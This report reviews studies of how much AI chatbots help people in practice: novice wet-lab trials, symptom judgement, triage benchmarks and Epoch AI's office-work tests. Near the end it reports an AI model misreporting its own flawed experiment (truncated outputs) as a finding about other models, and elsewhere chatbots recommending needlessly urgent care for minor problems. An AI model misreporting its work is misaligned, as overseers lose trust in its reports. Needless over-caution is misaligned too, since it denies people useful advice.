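The participants seem to have noticed the chatbots' limits. Between weeks two and eight, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. The programmers in METR's first trial, however, still believed after the study that AI had saved them time. Failed experiments may have given the laboratory participants clearer feedback than the programmers got, but neither trial tested this.

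Low statistical power explains why the trial could not tell a modest benefit from none, but not why the chatbots helped less. The other explanations could all be partly right, and the trial did not vary those factors separately.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what percentage of each study group would complete the core tasks.

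| | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters' predictions came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists' were furthest away. But the virologists expected the smallest proportional benefit from chatbots. Their medians imply a success rate about 1.3 times as high with chatbots, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters, and 1.3 is closer to the trial's pooled estimate. The virologists may have overestimated beginners more than they overestimated chatbots. However, dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals expected, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

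Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial's results may not have caused the whole change.

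A small change makes sense given how imprecise the trial was. Participants also received the materials and equipment, did simplified versions of some of the work, and did each task separately, so completing all of the tasks would not show that someone could make a dangerous virus independently. The results also provide little evidence about how many people would want to make one.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with newer chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success only roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because many other things have to happen before an outbreak.

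### Novices and experts

Even a precise trial of novices might measure the wrong group. Critics of the laboratory trial argue that people with some training are more dangerous, because they need help with only a few steps and can tell good advice from bad. If the critics are right, a model would become useful to a trained biologist well before it could guide a beginner through a whole procedure, so a large effect in trials of novices would come too late as a warning. Two past cases give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an experienced biodefence researcher.

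The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, there would be 300 such people in a country of 300 million, but an expected 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. A small increase in what novices can do might therefore matter more than a large increase for experts. But this calculation assumes that training is unrelated to intent, and it includes people who may have no realistic chance of success with or without AI.

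The disagreement depends partly on what holds each group back. Experts already have the necessary skills, so they have less to gain from a chatbot, while novices may have too many gaps for a chatbot to fill. People with training in a neighbouring field might gain the most. The laboratory trial cannot settle this because it recruited only beginners, whose range of experience was narrow. Within that range, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of chatbots on how well participants grew cells.

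Studies of written work offer limited evidence on experts. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about creating biological threats. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A 2026 trial by Anthropic found a clearer benefit for biologists with doctorates, who scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though reviewers judged none of their plans fully workable. Both studies scored written answers, so they don't resolve the question about laboratory work that the two studies of novices raised.

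Experts are harder to study in the laboratory because they are scarce and differ widely in skill. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a comparable task without it, and half start with AI. Each expert's results with AI are compared with their own results without it, so these differences matter less. However, the two tasks have to be equally difficult, and what an expert learns on the first may help with the second. Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of this kind with experts in a laboratory.

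### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with models from 2026. The closest evidence is Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis, in which newer models gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. In one example, a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and the right method for joining them, while a mid-2025 model got both wrong.

Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test where beginners with mid-2025 chatbots had scored 28%. The newer models took the test without a beginner, so better models may not explain the whole increase. The higher scores are evidence that beginners now have access to better advice, but not that they would use it well.

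Better advice could improve results on the DNA task in particular, since wrong recommendations were common there and few people passed. The effect on the core sequence would also depend on how many of the people who passed could produce the virus. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change in future trials. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with chatbots would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the advice.

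## Whether chatbots help people judge their symptoms

Good advice from a chatbot helps only if people can get it and act on it. Far more people ask chatbots for advice about symptoms than about laboratory work. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

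Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people judge symptoms with a chatbot's help. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given a full description of a case. People who talked to the same models named one only about a third of the time, less often than people who used their ordinary sources.

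### Two outcomes with different results

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until they agreed on the right place to seek care in each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose one of five options ranging from self-care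 to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

A response counted as identifying the conditions correctly if it named at least one from the doctors' list. Fewer than 34.5% of responses from chatbot users did so. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users succeeded, that implies a success rate of about 47% in the control group, or 1.4 times as high. The control group also named more of the "red flag" conditions, the serious ones that need ruling out.

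None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right place to seek care. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 responses per group, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, and slightly wider because most people gave two responses. The trial could therefore have missed a small benefit or harm.

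The score for seeking care is all-or-nothing, so Bean and colleagues also compared how urgent people's choices were. In random pairings of a GPT-4o user's response with a control response, the GPT-4o user chose the more urgent care 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. Because people mostly underestimated urgency, this would be a slight improvement, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

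A trial that scored only the conditions people named would have shown that chatbots made people worse at judging symptoms, while one that scored only their choice of care would have shown no clear effect. Bean and colleagues write in their online summary that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment", which is true for naming conditions but isn't supported by the result for choosing care. For most patients, the choice of care matters more, because a doctor can make the diagnosis later. The control group named conditions better but did not choose care better, so a test of diagnosis would have been a poor substitute for a test of those choices.

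People's opinions of chatbots were also a poor guide to whether the chatbots helped them. After the trial, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, though they had done no better on either outcome.

### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues measured how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage, from the full scenario to the user's answer:

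| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate at which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the user's final answer. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, users included a relevant condition in their answers after only about half of the conversations where one came up. Of the three models, Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, though chance could explain its lead.

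Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates the loss, because it does not penalise listing wrong conditions. A user who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69% without understanding the case any better. The models may also have scored well alone partly because they listed more conditions than people do.

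Poor communication explains less of the result for choosing care, because the models themselves were not very good at it. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right care 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Their average of 56.3% is only about 13 points above what people achieved. Even with perfect communication, people would have received the wrong advice in about 44% of cases.

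### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be between about 36% and 70%. One user with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest.

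The models made mistakes as well. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, a model wrote mainly about a minor term in the user's message, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

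It is sometimes hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot was at fault. Two people given the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. A doctor would probably have asked the first person how the headache started.

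Some users recovered from early mistakes in the conversation. One person given the kidney-stone scenario corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms, and reached the right answer. Medical training does not guarantee that people will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

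### Why simulated patients were a poor substitute

Testing chatbots on hundreds of people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. They gave GPT-4o each full scenario and the two questions, and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and get help from one of the three models. They ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in total.

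| | Relevant condition named | Right care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing care. It was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing care, depending on the model, and no higher at naming conditions.

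The weak relationship for choosing care is weaker evidence against the simulation than it appears, because the simulated patients were right either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations, whereas people's answers were more mixed. If people succeeded 30% of the time wherever the simulated patients always failed, and 60% wherever they always succeeded, people would score only 3 points higher for every 10 points in the simulation, even though the simulation had perfectly separated the easy scenarios from the hard ones. This cannot explain the result for naming conditions, which showed no upward trend. But each comparison used only ten scenarios, and the intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate relationship.

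The most likely reason for the failure is that a language model playing a patient is easier to help than most people are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises research showing that models told to play users are predictable, cooperative and well organised. One model playing every patient will also tend to leave out the same details each time, whereas hundreds of people will leave out different ones.

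Newer simulations try to imitate real users more closely. Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEDPI* that earlier simulated patients revealed key information too early. Their 366 simulated patients have memories and changing emotions, and withhold information selectively. Other language models then score the 7,097 conversations on 105 dimensions. The simulator in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) draws on 10,965 real conversations between people and chatbots, and varies how much the user reveals in the first message. *MTDiag* (2026) simulates users with a model built for that purpose rather than a general-purpose chatbot.

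These simulations are much more detailed than Bean and colleagues' version, but that doesn't show that they predict what happens with people. Researchers often check whether what a simulated patient says matches its medical record. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a language model judged that 96.6% of 8,210 medical details matched. A simulator could pass that check and still mention where a pain is when a real patient would have forgotten to. A better check is to run the same chatbots on the same cases with both people and simulated patients, as Bean and colleagues did, and compare the results.

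Scores on medical exam questions were also largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. The researchers picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Some of the scores were imprecise, since the tinnitus scenario had only six matching questions. But even a precise score would not measure whether someone can describe their own symptoms or choose between a chatbot's suggestions, because a multiple-choice question supplies all the relevant symptoms and a short list of answers.

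### What the trial leaves open

The participants were acting out written scenarios, so they had no pain or fear and did not have to find their own words for their symptoms. Real patients would probably try harder than people earning £2.25 for an online study, and could answer questions that the scenario did not cover. These differences could make the trial's success rates too high or too low, and change the comparison between chatbots and web searches. The scenarios covered common conditions with familiar symptoms, so chatbots might help more with rare ones.

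The models tested are also out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will benefit. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers replies that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. This only partly answers the objection, because tests without users, such as one of ChatGPT Health, can show that a chatbot's advice is still flawed but not whether people now benefit more from using it.

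The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It ran from April to July 2025 and randomly assigned 6,360 adults to use a search engine or a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1) on one of 48 written cases. Participants answered before and after using the tool, so the trial can measure how much each tool changed their judgement. Its registry entry lists it as complete but gives no results.

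The exclusion rules described in the entry could bias the comparison. The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. The cutoffs may differ because using a chatbot takes longer. But the stricter cutoff would remove more hurried people from the DeepSeek group, and if hurried people give worse answers, this would make the chatbot look better than it was.

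### Real patients before an appointment

There is little evidence about what people do after consulting a chatbot. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of chatbots for judging symptoms mostly measured what people said they intended to do, and seldom measured whether they followed the advice or sought care.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did use real patients. It tested Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, patients described their problem to AMIE by text while a doctor watched. AMIE asked questions, summarised what it had understood and invited corrections before it suggested any diagnoses. These steps address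 the problem of missing information in Bean and colleagues' trial.

AMIE's suggestions included the diagnosis in the patient's record eight weeks later in 90% of cases. But AMIE could give up to seven suggestions, and Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that the first was right in 56% of cases. The final diagnoses were also not entirely independent of AMIE, because the clinic's doctors received its suggestions before the appointment. Doctors returned a questionnaire for 60 consultations and had read AMIE's report in 44 of them.

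The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but with only 98 patients in the final analysis, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 4%. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the supervisors found one hallucination (a statement with no basis in fact) and clarified medical points in five cases.

The study shows that the chatbot AMIE can take a useful history from real patients, at least from English-speaking adults who have a computer and a single non-psychiatric complaint. It does not show whether AMIE helps patients judge their symptoms, because the study had no control group, every patient had already decided to see a doctor, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies.

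### Microsoft's simulated cases

The most striking recent scores come from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents discuss a case, ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors with reference materials |
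|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency-department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

MAI-DxO started with a brief description and had to choose what else to ask, which makes the study more demanding than an exam question or Bean and colleagues' test of models alone. But no patients took part. Another AI agent answered MAI-DxO's questions from the case records (*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests*, 2026). When a record lacked the answer, that agent could make one up, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). The study therefore didn't test how the system handles people who forget symptoms or misunderstand questions, or what people decide to do with its diagnosis.

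The emergency cases also all came from patients whom the hospital had admitted, so they are weak evidence about people who could safely have stayed at home. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would have scored well below 100%.

The comparison with doctors depends on which doctors took part and what help they had. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the work, reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the doctors' rate. In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO scored about the same on such cases, but that was only 2.3 times the doctors' score. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams, who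 were not part of the comparison, usually handle cases this hard.

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, and MAI-DxO's coordination added about four points. The coordination helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

These results are consistent with Bean and colleagues'. Models in both studies did well when given accurate case information directly, but only Bean and colleagues tested what members of the public could do with a model's help. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that tested AMIE, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions. To learn whether the system helps patients make better decisions, they would also need to compare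 these patients' choices with those of similar patients who had not used it.

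## Emergency triage: lettered answers and free answers

In the symptom studies, coarse tests such as exam questions made chatbots look more helpful than they were to real users, but a coarse test of ChatGPT Health gave an alarming result. OpenAI launched this service in January 2026, partly to advise people how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Other researchers soon argued that much of this failure came from making the chatbot answer with a letter. But when they gave other models the original cases, free answers scored worse on emergencies than lettered ones.

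### How the study worked

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Each of these 60 cases had 16 variants, which combined two races and two sexes, with or without a misleading remark (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious) and with or without an obstacle to getting care. The researchers put all 960 prompts to ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January, each in a new conversation.

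The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message. It had to give a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

Three physicians decided the right answers. For half the cases they accepted only one letter, and for the others they accepted two neighbouring letters. ChatGPT Health's results on the cases with one right letter were:

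| Right answer | Cases | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor in a few weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor in 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Fixed letters made the answers easy to score consistently. In the published peer reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a referee suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters and did not try other prompts, but added a warning that free answers might hedge more. They had systematically varied four features of the patient's message but used the same answer format in all 960 prompts, so they could not tell from their data whether the format mattered.

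### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 52% comes from 64 responses to four cases, which describe only two illnesses. One is an asthma attack. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in a man with type 1 diabetes. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the errors for each case:

| Emergency | Rated too low |
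|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Treating the 64 responses as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 64%. Readers could learn little from that interval about emergencies in general, because the 16 variants of each case were closer to 16 repeats than to 16 different patients.

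Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Including them would cut the error rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in practice, because the researchers didn't choose the illnesses to match what users ask about. They suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but misses those whose danger depends on how they develop. The results fit that explanation, but two illnesses are too few to establish it.

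The rate also depends heavily on whether the asthma case has only one right answer. The patient has been wheezing for 12 hours, and using his inhaler four times has brought only partial relief. In the fuller version, a raised carbon dioxide level suggests that his breathing may be starting to fail. The symptoms-only version omits this result, but the physicians still accepted only D. If they had also accepted C for both versions, only the five ketoacidosis errors would remain, or 16% of the 32 ketoacidosis responses.

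### Changing one element at a time

If two prompts differ in only one element, and their answers differ by more than answers from repeated runs of the same prompt do, that element caused the difference. When several elements change at once, the answers don't show which change mattered.

In the ChatGPT Health study, ChatGPT Health responded to one message about suicidal thoughts with a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 that added normal test results. Adding the results evidently suppressed the banner. But in another scenario about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants with test results and only seven of the 16 without them. A comparison like this can identify a cause in one case without showing that it has the same effect in others.

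Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, used the method to challenge the 52% figure. Their first experiment, which Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera published in March, tested five models on 17 new scenarios. Accuracy averaged 63.6% with an exam-style prompt and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free answers. Both the answer format and the model's standing instructions changed between the two conditions, so it is unclear which caused the gain.

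The team then started from a lettered prompt and changed one constraint at a time on an asthma case and a ketoacidosis case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 5 of 10 attempts. It still scored 5 of 10 when the researchers told it not to use outside knowledge, banned clarifying questions or limited the length of its answer. When they let it answer freely, it scored 10 of 10. They repeated the comparison of answer formats 25 times per model on the asthma case:

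| Model | Emergency care recommended with letters | Emergency care recommended with free answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the changes in the first three models. Having to choose a letter made them fail on this case. Repeating the case 25 times makes that result more certain, but doesn't show whether it holds for other cases. Language models also wrote the scenarios, under a doctor's direction, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have hinted at the answers. Language models graded the free answers too, which required interpretation that the lettered answers did not. The experiment did not include ChatGPT Health itself.

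### The challenge on the original cases

The pattern did not hold when the team used Ramaswamy and colleagues' own prompts. On the symptoms-only asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants and Claude Opus 4.6 in only seven. Opus had done far better with lettered answers on the new asthma case. On the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, Opus recommended emergency care in all eight variants without the misleading remark, but in only one of the eight that included it.

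Removing the constraints did not help either. The team tried this with five models on the same two cases, for ten combinations in total. With the exact prompt, six of the ten led to a recommendation of emergency care. Without the constraints, only one of those six did so in both repeats, and none of the other four improved. The sample is very small, but these results don't support the idea that free answers generally improve triage.

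The current version of the paper, from October 2026, adds a much larger experiment. It runs all 60 original cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and with either lettered or free answers. A doctor checked that the rewrites kept the facts.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy on all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
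|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The table also shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is made. Researchers can find this only by testing the changes together. Compared with the original prompt, putting the message in a patient's voice raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and allowing a free answer lowered it by 1.2. If these effects added up, making both changes would give 83.2%. The actual figure was 78.7%, because free answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the message was in a patient's voice.

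Even this design does not isolate the answer format perfectly. The free-answer version of the original prompt also omitted the lines about clarifying questions and using only the information supplied. The lettered version of the prompt in the patient's voice told the model not to explain its answer, whereas the original prompt had asked for an explanation.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed their conclusion accordingly. The March title named the format as the cause, "not model capability", while the October title reads "not only model capability". They also say their earlier claim, that natural conversation rescues triage, does not hold in general.

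The emergency figures come from the same four cases as the original 52%, so they have the same weakness. The 16.7% is also not evidence that these six models are safer than ChatGPT Health, because they were tested on only the plainest variant of each case. ChatGPT Health made one error on those four prompts, or 25%.

Smaller models also respond to the format in different ways. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that anyone can download on the 60 cases. With messages in a patient's voice, free answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 for Gemma 3 12B and by 7 for Qwen3-8B, though chance could explain the Qwen3-8B result. Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% with the usual letters, 69.8% when the letters were shuffled among the options, and 71.7% with free answers. Its trouble with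 the lettered format therefore came mostly from the particular arrangement of the options.

### Advice that falls between two letters

The free answers that counted as errors were often more urgent than their grades suggest. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically said the man probably had ketoacidosis and should check his blood sugar and ketones immediately. They told him to get medical care that day, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or he could not take them. The scale has no letter for this advice, which is more urgent than C, which allows up to 48 hours, but doesn't send everyone to the emergency room, as D does.

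Two language models graded each response on its main recommendation and ignored any conditions attached to it. Across the four emergencies, 48 of their 96 grades were below D, and all 48 were C. On the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, one grader counted three of the 12 free answers as D and the other counted six. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

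The models may have given less urgent advice when they wrote freely, or the grading may have made similar advice look less urgent. The experiment can't separate the two, because each format produced a new response. To measure the effect of grading alone, researchers would have to score the same response both ways.

The symptoms-only asthma case is different, because the models usually fell short of D in every format. They chose D in 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt and in 2 of 12 when asked for a letter after the patient's message, and the graders found no D among the 12 free answers to that message. The main dispute here is whether D is the right answer. A doctor on Fraile Navarro's team did not think the case required a D, and judged the two free answers sampled from the disputed emergency cases to be safe. That is one doctor's opinion of a few responses, whereas the three physicians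 on the other side based their ratings on published guidelines and agreed closely across the full set of cases. All four had co-written the studies in question, so an independent panel's judgment would carry more weight.

### Replies and later tests

OpenAI objected to the study's format. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a member of OpenAI's health team, who said that when the company reran the cases and let the model answer naturally, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning ones. A company spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the service is built for conversations with follow-up questions. Asking for more information may be sensible, but the 80% figure doesn't show what the model would have advised after getting it, or what it would have told someone who never replied.

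Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Fraile Navarro's team. They argue in their paper that the test was, if anything, too easy, because real users give less complete information and misapply advice. Their data only partly support this. In cases with one right letter, ChatGPT Health chose it 77.9% of the time when given the patient's test results and 54.6% of the time without them. But it rated emergencies too low more often with the results (56%) than without (47%), a difference that chance could explain.

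*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The 95% interval for ChatGPT-5.5's error rate is roughly 2% to 19%. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models. Both of these later results suggest that newer models handle urgent problems fairly well, but neither comes from the cases behind the 52%.

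There is more agreement that chatbots are too cautious about minor problems. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, from April 2026, found that in 88% of their errors, the models recommended more urgent care than necessary. With an ordinary prompt, the models recognised both emergency cases every time but gave the right advice in only 13% of responses to cases people could treat themselves. The results were similar when the models had only two options, so the four-letter scale probably did not cause the excess caution.

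The confidence ratings in these tests do not give users a reliable warning of errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 emergencies too low and reported high confidence every time. ChatGPT Health's ratings did not predict its errors either, after Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty.

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of the dispute, which would give ChatGPT Health the original cases and let it ask questions before its final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model gets the same information when it asks for it. In their larger experiment, about 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on information the model did not have, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Scripted replies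 would show whether the models send the patient to the emergency room when the reply gives a high reading, but not how many patients would take the reading, or go to hospital if they couldn't.

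## Benchmark scores and professional work

Companies that want AI to do office work often have little evidence beyond benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared such scores with performance on the everyday work of one employer, Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch AI's own tasks, which it graded by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models in the study met the standard for staff on any task.

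### What a score of 65% means

Epoch AI ran a first round of these tests in October 2026, with slightly older models. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

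Epoch AI scored the work against a rubric listing what it would expect from a member of staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items, and that 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back any work that scored below 100%.

This gives the study two scores for the same work. If only finished tasks count, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tie at zero, so a manager who wants to stop checking the work has no reason to prefer either. The 17-point gap on the other score matters more to someone who plans to correct the drafts, but it doesn't measure how much correcting the drafts would need, because some items are much harder than others. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer.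 It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone correcting that report would have to notice the mistake before they could fix it.

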